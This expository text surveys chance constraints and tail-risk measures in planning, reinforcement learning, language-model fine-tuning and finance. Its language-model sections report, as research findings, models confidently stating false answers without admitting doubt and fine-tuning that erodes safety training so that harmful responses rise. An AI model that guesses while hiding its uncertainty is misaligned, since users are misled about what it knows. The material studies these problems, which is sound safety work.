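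The quantile of a total cost isn't the sum of the quantiles at each step, so the ordinary policy gradient doesn't apply. Hau and colleagues' recursion for VaR handles this exactly by passing a risk level from step to step. Jung and colleagues use an approximation, adding an artificial cost to each step so that the expected total roughly equals the quantile. The artificial cost is positive for moves that are especially common in runs whose total lands exactly on the quantile. To calculate it, they train a neural network to estimate several quantiles and fit a Weibull distribution, whose tail can fall quickly or slowly, to the highest ones.

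The error bound assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes, so that all randomness comes from the policy, and that the cost distribution is smooth. Two of the three test tasks violated the first assumption because new goals appeared at random locations.

In each task, a robot had to reach a series of goals while touching other objects at most 15 times. The allowed probability of exceeding 15 touches was 10% in some experiments and 20% in others. An agent that kept its average number of touches near 15 exceeded 15 in about 35% of runs. After training, the quantile method's violation rate stayed close to the chosen limit in all three tasks.

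A rival method limited the CVaR, which should have been stricter, but it broke the limits in two of the three tasks. It assumed that the total cost was normally distributed, which can badly understate the tail. Suppose the cost has an exponential distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 5. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation puts the average of the worst 1% at 18.3. If the limit were 18.3, the policy would therefore appear to satisfy a 1% CVaR constraint, but its cost would exceed the limit in 2.6% of runs.

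### One set of samples for every policy

None of these methods can certify the policy it returns. Testing each candidate separately would be infeasible in a large problem, since even 176 states and five actions allow about 10¹²³ policies that assign one action to each state. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) presents a way to certify all the candidates with the same samples. The agent knows the rewards and costs but not the transition probabilities, and has a simulator that can draw a next state for any state and action. The discounted total cost must stay within a budget with probability at least 1 − δ.

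For any policy, Lu and Yi build a table of violation probabilities by adding the remaining budget to the state and working backwards, as in planning for a target. The entry q(s, b, t) is the probability of exceeding the budget by the end of the run, given state s and remaining budget b at time t. To keep the table finite, they round each cost up and the starting budget down, and set aside part of the budget for all costs after a cut-off time. Any run that stays within budget after these adjustments also stays within the original budget.

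The recursion needs the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know, so Lu and Yi draw n samples for each state and action and collect all the distributions p that are reasonably compatible with the observed frequencies. Each step of the recursion then uses the worst of them:

q̄(s, b, t) = max over plausible p of Σ p(s′) × q̄(s′, b − c, t + 1)

Here c is the discounted cost of the policy's action. Some of the plausible distributions include next states that never appeared in the samples. With the settings of the power-grid experiment, a next state absent from 1,000 samples could still have a probability of up to 3.0%, and one absent from 5,000 samples up to 0.7%.

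If the true distribution for every state and action is among the plausible ones, q̄ is at least as high as the true violation probability for every policy, including one the agent chose after looking at the data. The samples only have to be good enough for each of the 880 state-action pairs in the example, not for each of the 10¹²³ policies. The agent can search for the policy with the highest estimated return among those whose q̄ is safely below δ. If there are none, it reports that the problem is unresolved.

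### How many samples it takes

Let S and A be the numbers of states and actions. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the total number of samples needed is

S × A × [1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)]

With this many samples, the agent very probably returns a policy that meets the chance constraint and earns at most ε less than the best policy whose violation probability (under the rounded test) is at most δ − ρ, where ρ is a safety margin. The return can be as high as 1/(1 − γ), so the two terms are equal when ε and ρ are the same fraction of their ranges. For example, if γ is 0.99, ε is 0.5 out of 100 and ρ is 0.5 percentage points, each term is 4 million. Certifying safety then takes about as much data as learning which policy earns most. The previous best bound grew with the square of the number of states.

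Lu and Yi also prove that no method with this kind of simulator can do substantially better on every problem. In the hardest cases, each state has one action that is slightly safer than the others, and a method can identify it only by sampling repeatedly. These cases have violation limits of roughly 22% or more, so they don't show that very small limits need as many samples as the formula gives. Since ρ can't exceed δ, a limit of one in a million would make 1/ρ² at least a trillion.

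The result also assumes that each action has only a few possible next states, with a known maximum, and that the agent has a planning oracle, a procedure that finds the best certified policy. Lu and Yi show that finding this policy is NP-hard even when every transition is known and deterministic, because the problem includes the knapsack problem as a special case. Under these assumptions, chance constraints therefore need not require much more data, but the computation remains as hard as before.

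### Tests on a battery and a toy problem

Lu and Yi's main experiment is a simulated electricity network with a battery that can charge, discharge or stay idle. The discounted overload of the power lines could exceed a threshold in at most 15% of runs. The agent chose among 145 candidate policies, few enough to check one by one. The table gives the results of 60 trials for each sample size:

| Samples per state and action | Trials that returned a policy | Trials that found the best safe candidate |
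|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,500 | 59 | 0 |
| 3,500 | 60 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 60 | 52 |
| 5,000 | 60 | 60 |

All 599 policies returned across the sample sizes met the limit under the rounded test. A method that limited the average cost to δ × d returned no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer, and never quite matched the best safe candidate. The best candidate's return of 4.464 was only slightly higher than the 4.452 of the more cautious candidate that the agent chose with fewer samples.

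The difference was larger in a toy problem with a violation limit of 13% and eight decisions between a safe and a risky action. With 8 million samples per state and action, the certified policies had an average return of 4.400, compared with 3.908 for the method that limits the average cost and 4.404 for the best safe policy.

With discounted costs, a policy for this problem can also satisfy the constraint even if it always fails, as long as it fails after at least 14 steps. A failure has a cost of 1, the budget is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.95, so the discounted cost is 0.51 for a failure after 13 steps and 0.49 for one after 14.

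Lu and Yi also trained a randomised policy on the toy problem with a likelihood-ratio gradient. They aimed for a violation rate of 12.3% to leave a margin, then picked one of the policies from training at random and tested it in about 602,000 new runs. Its measured rate was 12.62%, which was above the training target. Adding an allowance of 0.175 percentage points for sampling error gave 12.79%, which was still within the margin, so the policy passed. The safety guarantee comes from this test, so it holds however poorly the training went. For the return, Lu and Yi prove only that training approaches a point where small changes bring no clear improvement. The policy's return of 4.295 was about 5% below the best that a numerical search found.

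### Violations during training

An agent that ends up with a safe policy may break the limit many times while learning it. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) points out that Geibel's approach can learn to avoid car collisions or helicopter crashes only by experiencing them repeatedly. The hospital robot would break vials in about 250 of the 25,000 runs it needs for one accurate gradient. At a violation rate of 12%, about 20 million of the 168 million runs in Lu and Yi's policy-gradient training would have failed.

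Chen and colleagues' guarantee for the average policy comes closest to limiting violations during training, because each policy in the average also produces a training run. In the long run, at most a fraction δ of those runs would include a violation. However, the guarantee doesn't limit violations in the early runs, when the policy is usually at its worst, or cover the extra runs that the idealised method needs between changes in λ.

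An agent must know something about the dangers in advance to respect a limit from the first run, for example from a policy already known to be safe. Otherwise, it can violate the limit in a simulator while it learns, as in all of Lu and Yi's experiments. Their certificate then applies to the simulator's transition probabilities, and it covers the real system only if the real probabilities match.

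## Both objectives in training language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so researchers can treat it as a policy. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. After training the model on a large body of text, developers fine-tune it, often by reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning that rewards the model for passing a test uses the target objective. Some researchers add chance constraints so that fine-tuning doesn't make the model less safe.

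### Rewards for passing a test

A program can check a model's answer to a maths problem against a known answer, or run tests on code the model writes. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so the expected reward is the probability of passing.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analysed this kind of training for GRPO, the algorithm used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For each question, the model generates a group of answers. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a share p of the answers pass, each passing answer scores √((1 − p)/p) and each failing answer scores −√(p/(1 − p)). When 10% pass, these scores are 3 and −0.33, and when 90% pass, they are 0.33 and −3. Training therefore mainly reinforces rare successes on hard questions and discourages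 rare failures on easy ones.

GRPO also penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. Mroueh shows that the best policy in each round multiplies the reference model's probability of every passing answer to a question by one factor, and that of every failing answer by a smaller one. The pass rate converges to a level above the reference model's. For example, if the reference model passes 20% of the time and the penalty has a weight of 1, the pass rate first rises to about 75% and then settles at about 68%.

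Suppose the reference model's answers to a question fall into four groups:

| Answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, clearly explained | 5% | 17% |
| Correct, badly explained | 15% | 51% |
| Wrong | 72% | 29% |
| "I don't know" | 8% | 3% |

Clear explanations still make up only a quarter of the correct answers, because all correct answers earn the same reward. The model also admits ignorance less often, because "I don't know" earns 0, just like a wrong answer. Both effects occur because a target objective depends only on whether an outcome reaches the target. Mroueh's analysis assumes that the model can represent any policy, so real training would not follow these factors exactly.

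### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that scoring a right answer 1 and anything else 0 helps to explain why models confidently state falsehoods. If a model has a probability c of being right, answering scores c on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so any guess with some chance of being right is better than abstaining. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Even a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing one has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know".

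Developers also compare models on tests scored the same way. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

They propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence a model should have before it answers. Answering is then worthwhile if

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t and simplifying gives c > t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the threshold in their instructions. One model could then be the best at every threshold by answering more cautiously when the threshold is higher. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme still gives every error in a test the same penalty, whether it is a wrong birthday or a wrong drug dose.

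### Training a model to abstain

Telling a model the penalty for errors may not be enough to make it abstain when it should. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models of the time that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for each error. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 100, a model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong averages 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 points per question, while one that always abstains scores 0.

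Mohamadi and colleagues therefore put the penalty into the training reward: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for an error. This is the same rule as before, with a confidence threshold of λ/(1 + λ). They trained a separate copy of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, for each penalty and tested it on competition maths problems:

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
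| 0 | about 89% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors but also lost about one correct answer in 100. A penalty of 10 lost about 26 correct answers in 100 and prevented about 9 errors, which is worthwhile only if errors are very harmful.

Penalties can also make a model stop answering. On logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 led a smaller model to abstain every time. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of easy puzzles at one point but on only about 10% later. *KARL* (2026) describes a similar "abstention trap" early in training, when correct answers are rare. If every other answer in a group is wrong, an abstention has the highest reward and the algorithm reinforces it. Once the model only abstains, all rewards in the group are equal and learning stops.

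Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model that received the penalty in its prompt. It became only slightly more cautious as the penalty rose, and it did worse than the separate models. This result counts against Kalai and colleagues' hope that one model could adapt to any stated threshold.

Language models still often guess without saying so. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers expressed no doubt. Answers that expressed doubt were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for those that didn't, so the wording was only a weak guide to whether an answer was correct.

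### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach asks the model to state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the reward

R = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A correct answer earns 1 with full confidence and 0.75 with a confidence of 50%. A wrong answer earns −1 and −0.25 respectively.

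If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, and that reward is p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating that probability as its confidence. Some other standard measures of accuracy would not have this effect. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the squared one, an answer with a 30% chance of being correct would receive an average reward of about −0.31, even with a stated confidence of 0.3. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would receive 0, so the model would have a reason to give that answer instead.

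Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and separately on maths. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy:

| Training data and reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, pass or fail | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
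| Factual questions, with confidence term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Maths, pass or fail | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Maths, with confidence term | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

A model with 63% accuracy that claimed to be certain of every answer would have an error of 0.37. The confidence term almost removed this error on the factual questions with little loss of accuracy, but the average gap of 0.21 on other tasks is still large. The comparison also favours the new reward, since the pass-or-fail model was not trained to state its confidence. A separate classifier, trained to predict whether that model's answers were right, reduced the error to 0.07 on the factual questions, but it requires running a second large model.

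This reward doesn't train the model to abstain, because an honest guess never earns less than 0 on average. The user has to decide which answers to trust. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their models, which were trained with penalties, with one trained on this reward and told to abstain below a confidence threshold. Both did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but their models did better when errors were penalized.

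### Limiting how many safety examples get worse

Fine-tuning can also undo a model's safety training, so that it no longer refuses to help with crimes, for example. Most defences limit or penalise the average loss of safety. But the average can stay low while a few cases become much worse, just as the robot's average breakage is low because it rarely drops its crate, even though a drop breaks every vial.

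Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, use a chance constraint instead. They start from a set of prompts with safe responses. For each example i, they measure how much less likely the fine-tuned model is to give the safe response than the reference model was:

Δ_i = log(probability under the reference model) − log(probability under the fine-tuned model)

The constraint allows Δ_i to exceed a threshold τ in at most a fraction δ of the examples. In the main experiments, τ is 0.1 and δ is 5%, so the probability of the safe response may fall by more than about 10% in at most one example in 20.

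Training needs a gradient, so Entesari and Fazlyab replace the count of violations with a ramp that is never below it:

average of max(0, 1 + k × (Δ_i − τ)) ≤ δ

With slope k = 10 and τ = 0.1, the ramp simplifies to 10 × Δ_i for every example that got worse and 0 for the rest. The enforced constraint is therefore itself a limit on average degradation, which may be at most 0.005, counting improvements as zero. This guarantees the 5% limit on the examples used, and improvements on some examples can't make up for losses on others. But it is much stricter than the original constraint. If every example got worse by 0.006, the model would violate the enforced constraint, although every example would be far below the threshold of 0.1. The constraint also gives the same weight to every example that got worse, however severely.

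At each training step, the algorithm checks whether the ordinary update would use up the remaining slack too fast. Let v be the ordinary update and g the left side of the constraint minus the right side, so that g is negative when there is slack. The corrected update is

v − λ × ∇g, where λ = max(0, (∇g · v + κ × g)/|∇g|²)

This is the smallest change to v that keeps g from rising faster than −κ × g. Suppose the model has two parameters and is at the limit, so g = 0. If v = (3, 1) and ∇g = (0, 1), then λ = 1 and the corrected update is (3, 0). The correction keeps the part of the update that doesn't affect safety. When there is enough slack, λ is 0 and the update is unchanged.

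The limit would hold throughout training if the algorithm used the exact values of g and its gradient and took very small steps. In the experiments, it estimated them from ten safety examples at a time, so random errors could push the model over the limit. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a safety margin to allow for this. The method also roughly doubles the time for each training step.

### Results on three models

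Entesari and Fazlyab first trained three models on 5,000 safe responses. They then fine-tuned each one on a new task with 1,000 examples, half of which they had replaced with harmful requests and harmful answers. Finally, they gave the models 700 other harmful prompts and used a classifier to flag harmful responses. The results for school maths problems were:

| Model | Flagged before fine-tuning | Flagged, ordinary | Flagged, constrained | Maths accuracy before | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, constrained |
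|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 35.0% | 63.7% | 36.0% | 17.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 54.6% | 68.1% | 54.8% | 25.0% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.6% | 89.4% | 79.4% | 17.5% | 35.5% | 26.8% |

The constraint kept the share of flagged responses almost the same as before fine-tuning. The smallest model lost most of its improvement in maths as a result. On an easier task, judging whether film reviews were positive, the constrained models' accuracy was within about two percentage points of that from ordinary fine-tuning.

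The 5% limit applies to how many examples get worse relative to the reference model, not to how many responses are harmful. The classifier still flagged between about a third and four-fifths of responses. The reference models were also a poor standard. For the two larger models, the initial safety training had raised the share of flagged responses, from 43% to 55% for Qwen and from 55% to 79% for Llama.

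Changing the limit also had little effect. When Entesari and Fazlyab varied it from 1% to 20% for the smallest model, the share of flagged responses stayed between 30% and 32%. They interpret this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also means a developer could not use the limit to choose a level of harm.

### Confidence across training runs

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) attach a probability to the training procedure instead. They use people's comparisons of pairs of responses to train one model to score how helpful a response is and another to score how harmful it is. They aim to maximise average helpfulness while keeping average harm, as scored by the second model, at or below zero.

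The algorithm sets aside some of the prompts for a final test. It trains a candidate model on the rest, with a stricter harm limit so that the candidate is more likely to pass. It then uses the set-aside prompts to calculate an upper confidence bound on the candidate's average harm. If the bound is above zero, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model.

Suppose 90% of a candidate's responses have a harm score of −1 and 10% have a score of 8. The average is −0.1 and the standard deviation is 2.7. With 1,000 test responses in these proportions, the 95% upper bound on the average is −0.1 + 1.65 × 2.7/√1,000 = 0.04, so the candidate fails. With 3,000, the bound is −0.02 and the candidate passes.

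The 95% means that if a developer repeated the whole procedure with many new datasets, at most 5% of the runs would return a model whose true average harm was above the limit. This assumes that sample averages follow a normal distribution, which is roughly true for large samples. The 95% doesn't mean that 95% of responses are safe. In the example, one response in ten has a very high harm score, yet more data makes the algorithm more likely to accept the model.

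### Almost certain safety for each response

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) limits the harm of each individual response without retraining the model. The method gives each response a harm budget and adds the remaining budget to the state. A learned cost model assigns a nonnegative harm cost to each part of the response as the language model writes it. A response that exceeds its budget incurs an infinite penalty. Any policy with a nonzero chance of exceeding the budget therefore has an infinite expected cost, so an optimal policy with a finite expected cost stays within the budget with probability 1.

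No practical system can find that policy exactly. Ji and colleagues built an approximate version, InferenceGuard, which samples several continuations of the response, uses a small neural network to predict which ones will stay within the budget, and continues from the best one. It replaces the infinite penalty with a large finite one. Responses stayed within the budget 91.04% of the time for Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, and 100% of the time for Beaver-7B-v3, a model with safety training. The theorem's "almost surely" guarantee therefore doesn't hold for InferenceGuard with Alpaca-7B. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) to later work.

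The three methods' probabilities refer to different things:

| Method | What the probability ranges over | What the method limits | How it measures harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entesari and Fazlyab | Examples in a safety dataset | Degradation on each example | Probability of a stored safe response |
| Chittepu and colleagues | Training datasets, and so training runs | Average harm over prompts and responses | Learned harm score |
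| Ji and colleagues | Responses the model might generate | Total harm of each response | Learned harm score |

### What a harm score measures

The last two guarantees concern the learned score, which may differ from what people consider harmful. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) tested the harm score from Safe RLHF, the method that Chittepu and colleagues extended. One user asked how a character in a novel could pick a lock, and the response suggested calling a locksmith or waiting. The score rated this response unsafe. It also rated a refusal to help someone steal government data as unsafe, apparently because the refusal contained words such as "dangerous" and "unethical".

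Pandit and colleagues attribute part of the problem to training on comparisons. When people compare two harmless responses, they still have to mark one as more harmful. Safe RLHF also uses a safe or unsafe label for each response, but five responses have only five labels and ten possible comparisons, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels.

Chittepu and colleagues' score uses comparisons alone, and comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 1 to every score would therefore fit the data equally well. The candidate in the example would then have an average harm of 0.9 instead of −0.1 and would fail the test, although its responses would be the same. A limit of zero therefore has no fixed meaning until someone checks which scores correspond to acceptable responses.

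Pandit and colleagues train their own score only on safe and unsafe labels, and it agrees with human judgments about 92% of the time. But their method limits the average score, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular response is safe. Even a method that kept every response's score within a limit could allow harmful responses whose scores were wrong.

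## How often, but not how badly

A chance constraint discards most of the information in even an accurate measure of harm, because it considers only whether a violation occurs. If a scratch and a fatal crash are both violations, they count equally toward the limit. Suppose a driverless van may have a collision on at most 1% of its trips. One route has a 1.1% chance of scraping a parked car at walking pace, and another has a 0.9% chance of a head-on collision at full speed. The constraint rules out the first route and allows the second.

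### The cases a planner leaves out

A violation limit lets the planner leave some cases unprotected. A planner that minimises cost will leave out the cases that are most expensive to protect against, and these are often the worst. Suppose a warehouse faces three possible faults, no two of which can happen in the same year, and an unprotected fault may occur in at most 1% of years:

| Fault | Chance per year | Cost of protection | Damage without protection |
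|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped shelf | 0.9% | $100 | $1,000 |
| Broken conveyor | 0.9% | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Battery fire | 0.9% | $20,000 | $10 million |

The limit allows one unprotected fault. The cheapest plan protects the shelf and the conveyor for $1,100 and ignores the fire, which leaves expected damage of $90,000 a year. Protecting against the fire and the conveyor fault instead would cost $21,000 and reduce expected damage to $9. The planner makes the bad choice because its objective doesn't include damage. Even with this objective, it would protect against fire if a $50 sensor were enough, but protection against severe events usually costs more, as a higher sea wall does.

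In *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, Simeone (2026) proves a general version of this for agents that maximise VaR. Such an agent acts as if it were planning for the worst case within a set of situations whose total probability is at least 1 − α. The agent also optimises over the set, selecting the one whose worst case is mildest. For any given action, this set leaves out the situations in which the action turns out worst.

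### Larger losses under a loss limit

Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, showed that limiting the probability of a shortfall can make the worst losses larger than they would be with no limit. Their investor maximises the expected utility of final wealth, subject to wealth ending below a fixed floor with probability at most α. For any market outcome, the investor can buy a claim that pays $1 if that outcome occurs. Let ξ be the claim's price divided by the outcome's probability. This ratio is low in a boom and high in a crash, when money is scarce.

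In one of their examples, the investor has logarithmic utility, starts with 1 and has a floor of 0.90 and a limit of 1%. Without the limit, the best plan gives a final wealth of 1/ξ. With it, the best plan has three parts:

- If ξ is below 0.99, wealth is about 0.89/ξ.
- If ξ is between 0.99 and 2.23, wealth is exactly 0.90.
- If ξ is above 2.23, which happens with probability 1%, wealth is again about 0.89/ξ.

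The investor insures the middle range of outcomes by giving up about 11% of wealth in all the others, including the worst. At ξ = 2.23, wealth drops abruptly from 0.90 to 0.40.

Leaving the worst outcomes uninsured is the cheapest way to meet the limit, because wealth is furthest below the floor in those outcomes and each dollar of cover costs the most. Raising wealth to the floor costs about three times as much per unit of probability at ξ = 2.5 as at ξ = 1.5. Every investor with a binding limit of 1% therefore leaves the same 1% of outcomes uninsured, whatever their wealth or attitude to risk.

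Basak and Shapiro propose limiting the expected shortfall below the floor instead, with each shortfall valued at market prices. Their formulas give the following results for the example, with a limit of 0.01 on this value:

| Investor | Chance of ending below 0.90 | Average wealth in the worst 1% of outcomes | Average shortfall below 0.90, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 28% | 0.40 | 0.051 |
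| Limit on the probability | 1% | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| Limit on the expected shortfall | 3.3% | 0.65 | 0.004 |
| Full insurance | 0% | 0.90 | 0 |

The probability limit prevents most moderate losses and cuts the average shortfall by about nine-tenths. But regulators want such limits mainly to prevent losses large enough to bankrupt a firm and harm its creditors, and the limit makes those losses worse. The investor with a limit on the expected shortfall ends below the floor more often but has much more left in a crash.

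The probability limit also affects behaviour before the end of the period. If the market has fallen by mid-year but the investor could still recover to the floor, he gambles to get there, holding up to about 1.75 times as much in shares as an investor without a limit. In Basak and Shapiro's model, share prices swing more in falling markets and less in rising ones when many investors have such limits. They suggest that this could help explain the large losses of some banks and hedge funds in August 1998, but they don't test the explanation against data.

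The severity of the problem depends on how prices move. Basak and Shapiro assume prices change continuously. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) found that the possibility of sudden jumps moves the investor closer to full insurance and makes the problem less severe.

### Two safe positions that are unsafe together

Another objection is that two positions can each meet a limit on the probability of a loss but exceed it when combined. Suppose a bank holds two independent positions, each of which loses 100 with probability 4% and nothing otherwise. Each meets a 5% limit. The bank avoids a loss only if both positions do, which has a probability of 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16%. It therefore loses at least 100 with probability 7.84%, which is above the limit.

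Each position has a VaR of 0, meaning that it loses more than 0 with probability at most 5%, but the pair has a VaR of 100. The VaR of the pair is therefore greater than the sum of the separate VaRs. Philippe Artzner and co-authors criticised VaR for this in 1999 and proposed that a measure of risk should be subadditive, which means that the risk of a combination is never greater than the sum of the separate risks. Subadditivity is one of four properties that define what they called a coherent measure.

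CVaR passes this test. The worst 5% of outcomes for one position consists of the 4% in which it loses 100 and another 1% in which it loses nothing, so the average loss is 80. For the pair, the worst 5% consists of a 0.16% chance of losing 200 and a 4.84% chance of losing 100, so the average loss is 103.2. This is less than 160, the sum of the averages for the two separate positions.

The VaR limit also discourages diversification. If the bank put all its money into one of the positions, it would lose 200 with probability 4% and stay within the limit. Spreading the money reduces the chance of losing 200 from 4% to 0.16%, but the bank then exceeds the limit. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024), a survey of tail risk in planning and control, notes that VaR's lack of subadditivity makes it less useful when a robot has to assess several risks jointly.

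The problem is less serious for engineers who use Boole's inequality to divide a joint limit among the parts. They would allow each position a loss probability of only 2.5%, and both positions would exceed that limit. The error comes from giving every part the full limit. It also doesn't arise when the losses are jointly normal and the limit is below 50%, because the standard deviation of a sum is never greater than the sum of the standard deviations.

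### Limits that respond to size

Let X be the distance by which a run crosses the line, negative if the run stays on the safe side. Several limits on X take size into account, but not all of them also limit how often a run crosses the line:

| Limit | Condition | Guarantee about the chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint | P(X > 0) ≤ δ | At most δ |
| CVaR constraint | Average of the worst fraction δ of X ≤ 0 | At most δ |
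| Buffered probability | Buffered probability of crossing ≤ δ | At most δ |
| Integrated chance constraint | E(max(X, 0)) ≤ β | None for small crossings; at most β/s for crossings of s or more |
| Graded limits | P(X > x) ≤ a separate limit for each level x | At most the limit for the lowest level, if that level is 0 |

An integrated chance constraint limits the expected shortfall, much like Basak and Shapiro's alternative but without market prices. *On Integrated Chance Constraints in ALM for Pension Funds* (Toukourou and Dufresne, 2015) derives it from an ordinary chance constraint. A planner that works with sampled scenarios can use on-off variables, like those for avoiding obstacles, to lift the condition in a small share of scenarios, but these variables make the problem hard to solve. If each variable can instead take any value between off and on, the planner relaxes each condition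 only as far as necessary, and the limit on the share of lifted conditions becomes a limit on the average shortfall. If the model is linear, the problem is then linear too.

Toukourou and Dufresne applied this to a pension fund whose target was to hold assets worth at least 105% of its liabilities. Their model had 5,760 scenarios over five years and more than 600,000 variables, and a standard solver solved it in just over six minutes. The fund started with assets worth 92% of its liabilities. Raising the permitted average shortfall from 2.5% to 4% of liabilities lowered the first year's contributions from 30% to 27% of salaries. Raising the permitted shortfall above 4% made no difference, because the fund also had to reach 105% by the end of the fifth year.

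A limit on the average shortfall is harder to interpret than a limit on the probability of a shortfall. An average shortfall of one million is large for a small fund and trivial for a large one, so Toukourou and Dufresne express the limit as a share of liabilities. Limiting the average also allows frequent small failures. With a limit of 1% of liabilities, the chance of a shortfall of 20% or more is at most 5%, but the fund could fall short by 1% in every scenario.

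A CVaR constraint limits both how often violations occur and how large they are, but good outcomes can offset bad ones. The buffered probability, which R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Johannes Royset introduced in 2010 for structural design, makes this easy to see. It is the largest fraction of worst outcomes whose average is at or beyond the threshold. Keeping it at or below δ is the same as imposing the CVaR constraint.

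The hospital robot's target is 60 points. The worst 52.5% of yard runs average exactly 60, so the yard's buffered probability of missing the target is 52.5%, although the robot misses it in only 20% of runs there. The corridor has the same buffered probability, although the robot misses the target in only 10% of corridor runs and never by more than 5 points. The two match because the yard's runs of 70 to 80 points offset its failures at 20 and 50, while most corridor runs are too close to 60 to offset much. This is the wrong comparison if fast deliveries don't compensate the laboratory for late ones. A designer could instead impose both a chance constraint and an integrated chance constraint, which would limit the frequency and size of failures separately but bring back the hard on-off choices.

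Graded limits keep the language of probabilities. A designer might allow damage of any kind in 1% of runs, damage above $1,000 in 0.01% and damage above $100,000 in one run in a million. If no accident can cost more than $10 million, these limits keep the expected damage per run below

1% × $1,000 + 0.01% × $99,000 + 0.0001% × $9,900,000 = $29.80

A single 1% limit on any damage would allow up to $100,000. The planner can still treat different amounts of damage between two levels alike, such as $2,000 and $90,000. The limits on the most serious harms are also the strictest, so checking them takes the most test runs or the most trust in a model.

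### When crossing the line is fatal

Sometimes the size of a violation doesn't matter. In *Stochastic Programming with Probability Constraints*, Andrieu, Cohen and Vázquez-Abad (2007) distinguish between "quantitative" and "qualitative" failure. A power company's failure to meet demand is quantitative, because the size and duration of the shortfall matter. If pressure above a certain level is fatal, exceeding it is a qualitative failure, and only the probability of exceeding it matters. They argue that averaging the pressures beyond a fatal threshold is meaningless.

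CVaR can favour the more dangerous plan when harm depends only on whether a limit is crossed. Suppose any pressure above 10 bar is fatal. Plan A reaches 10.1 bar in 2% of runs, plan B reaches 20 bar in 0.5% of runs, and both stay at 9 bar otherwise. CVaR at the 2% level, the average pressure in the worst 2% of runs, is 10.1 bar for plan A and (0.5 × 20 + 1.5 × 9)/2 = 11.75 bar for plan B. A planner that minimised CVaR would therefore choose plan A, even though it is fatal four times as often as plan B.

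Andrieu and colleagues also prefer a probability limit because it separates the fatal pressure, which engineers determine, from the acceptable probability, which is all the decision-maker can negotiate. They object that the fatal pressure no longer appears in a CVaR limit. This objection is weaker, because a designer can set the CVaR limit equal to the fatal pressure. Plans A and B would then both fail to meet the limit.

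The defence applies only if all violations are about equally bad. A burst boiler may kill one operator or everyone in the building. When a company goes bankrupt, its shareholders lose the same amount however large its debts are, but its creditors lose more if the debts are larger. Because probability constraints are mathematically difficult, Andrieu and colleagues themselves recommend them only for qualitative failure and suggest measures such as CVaR for other cases.

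### What CVaR costs

CVaR is harder to estimate than a violation probability because it depends on how large rare losses are. Suppose a loss of 10,000 occurs in 0.1% of runs. It adds 0.001 × 10,000/0.05 = 200 to the average of the worst 5%, but a test of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of missing it. Missing it would lower the estimated violation rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

CVaR is also difficult to use in step-by-step planning. In 2015, Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed a recursion that passes a risk level from state to state, much like the recursion for VaR, and many later papers adopted it. Hau and colleagues proved in 2023 that this recursion can fail to find the best policy, no matter how finely the planner divides the risk levels.

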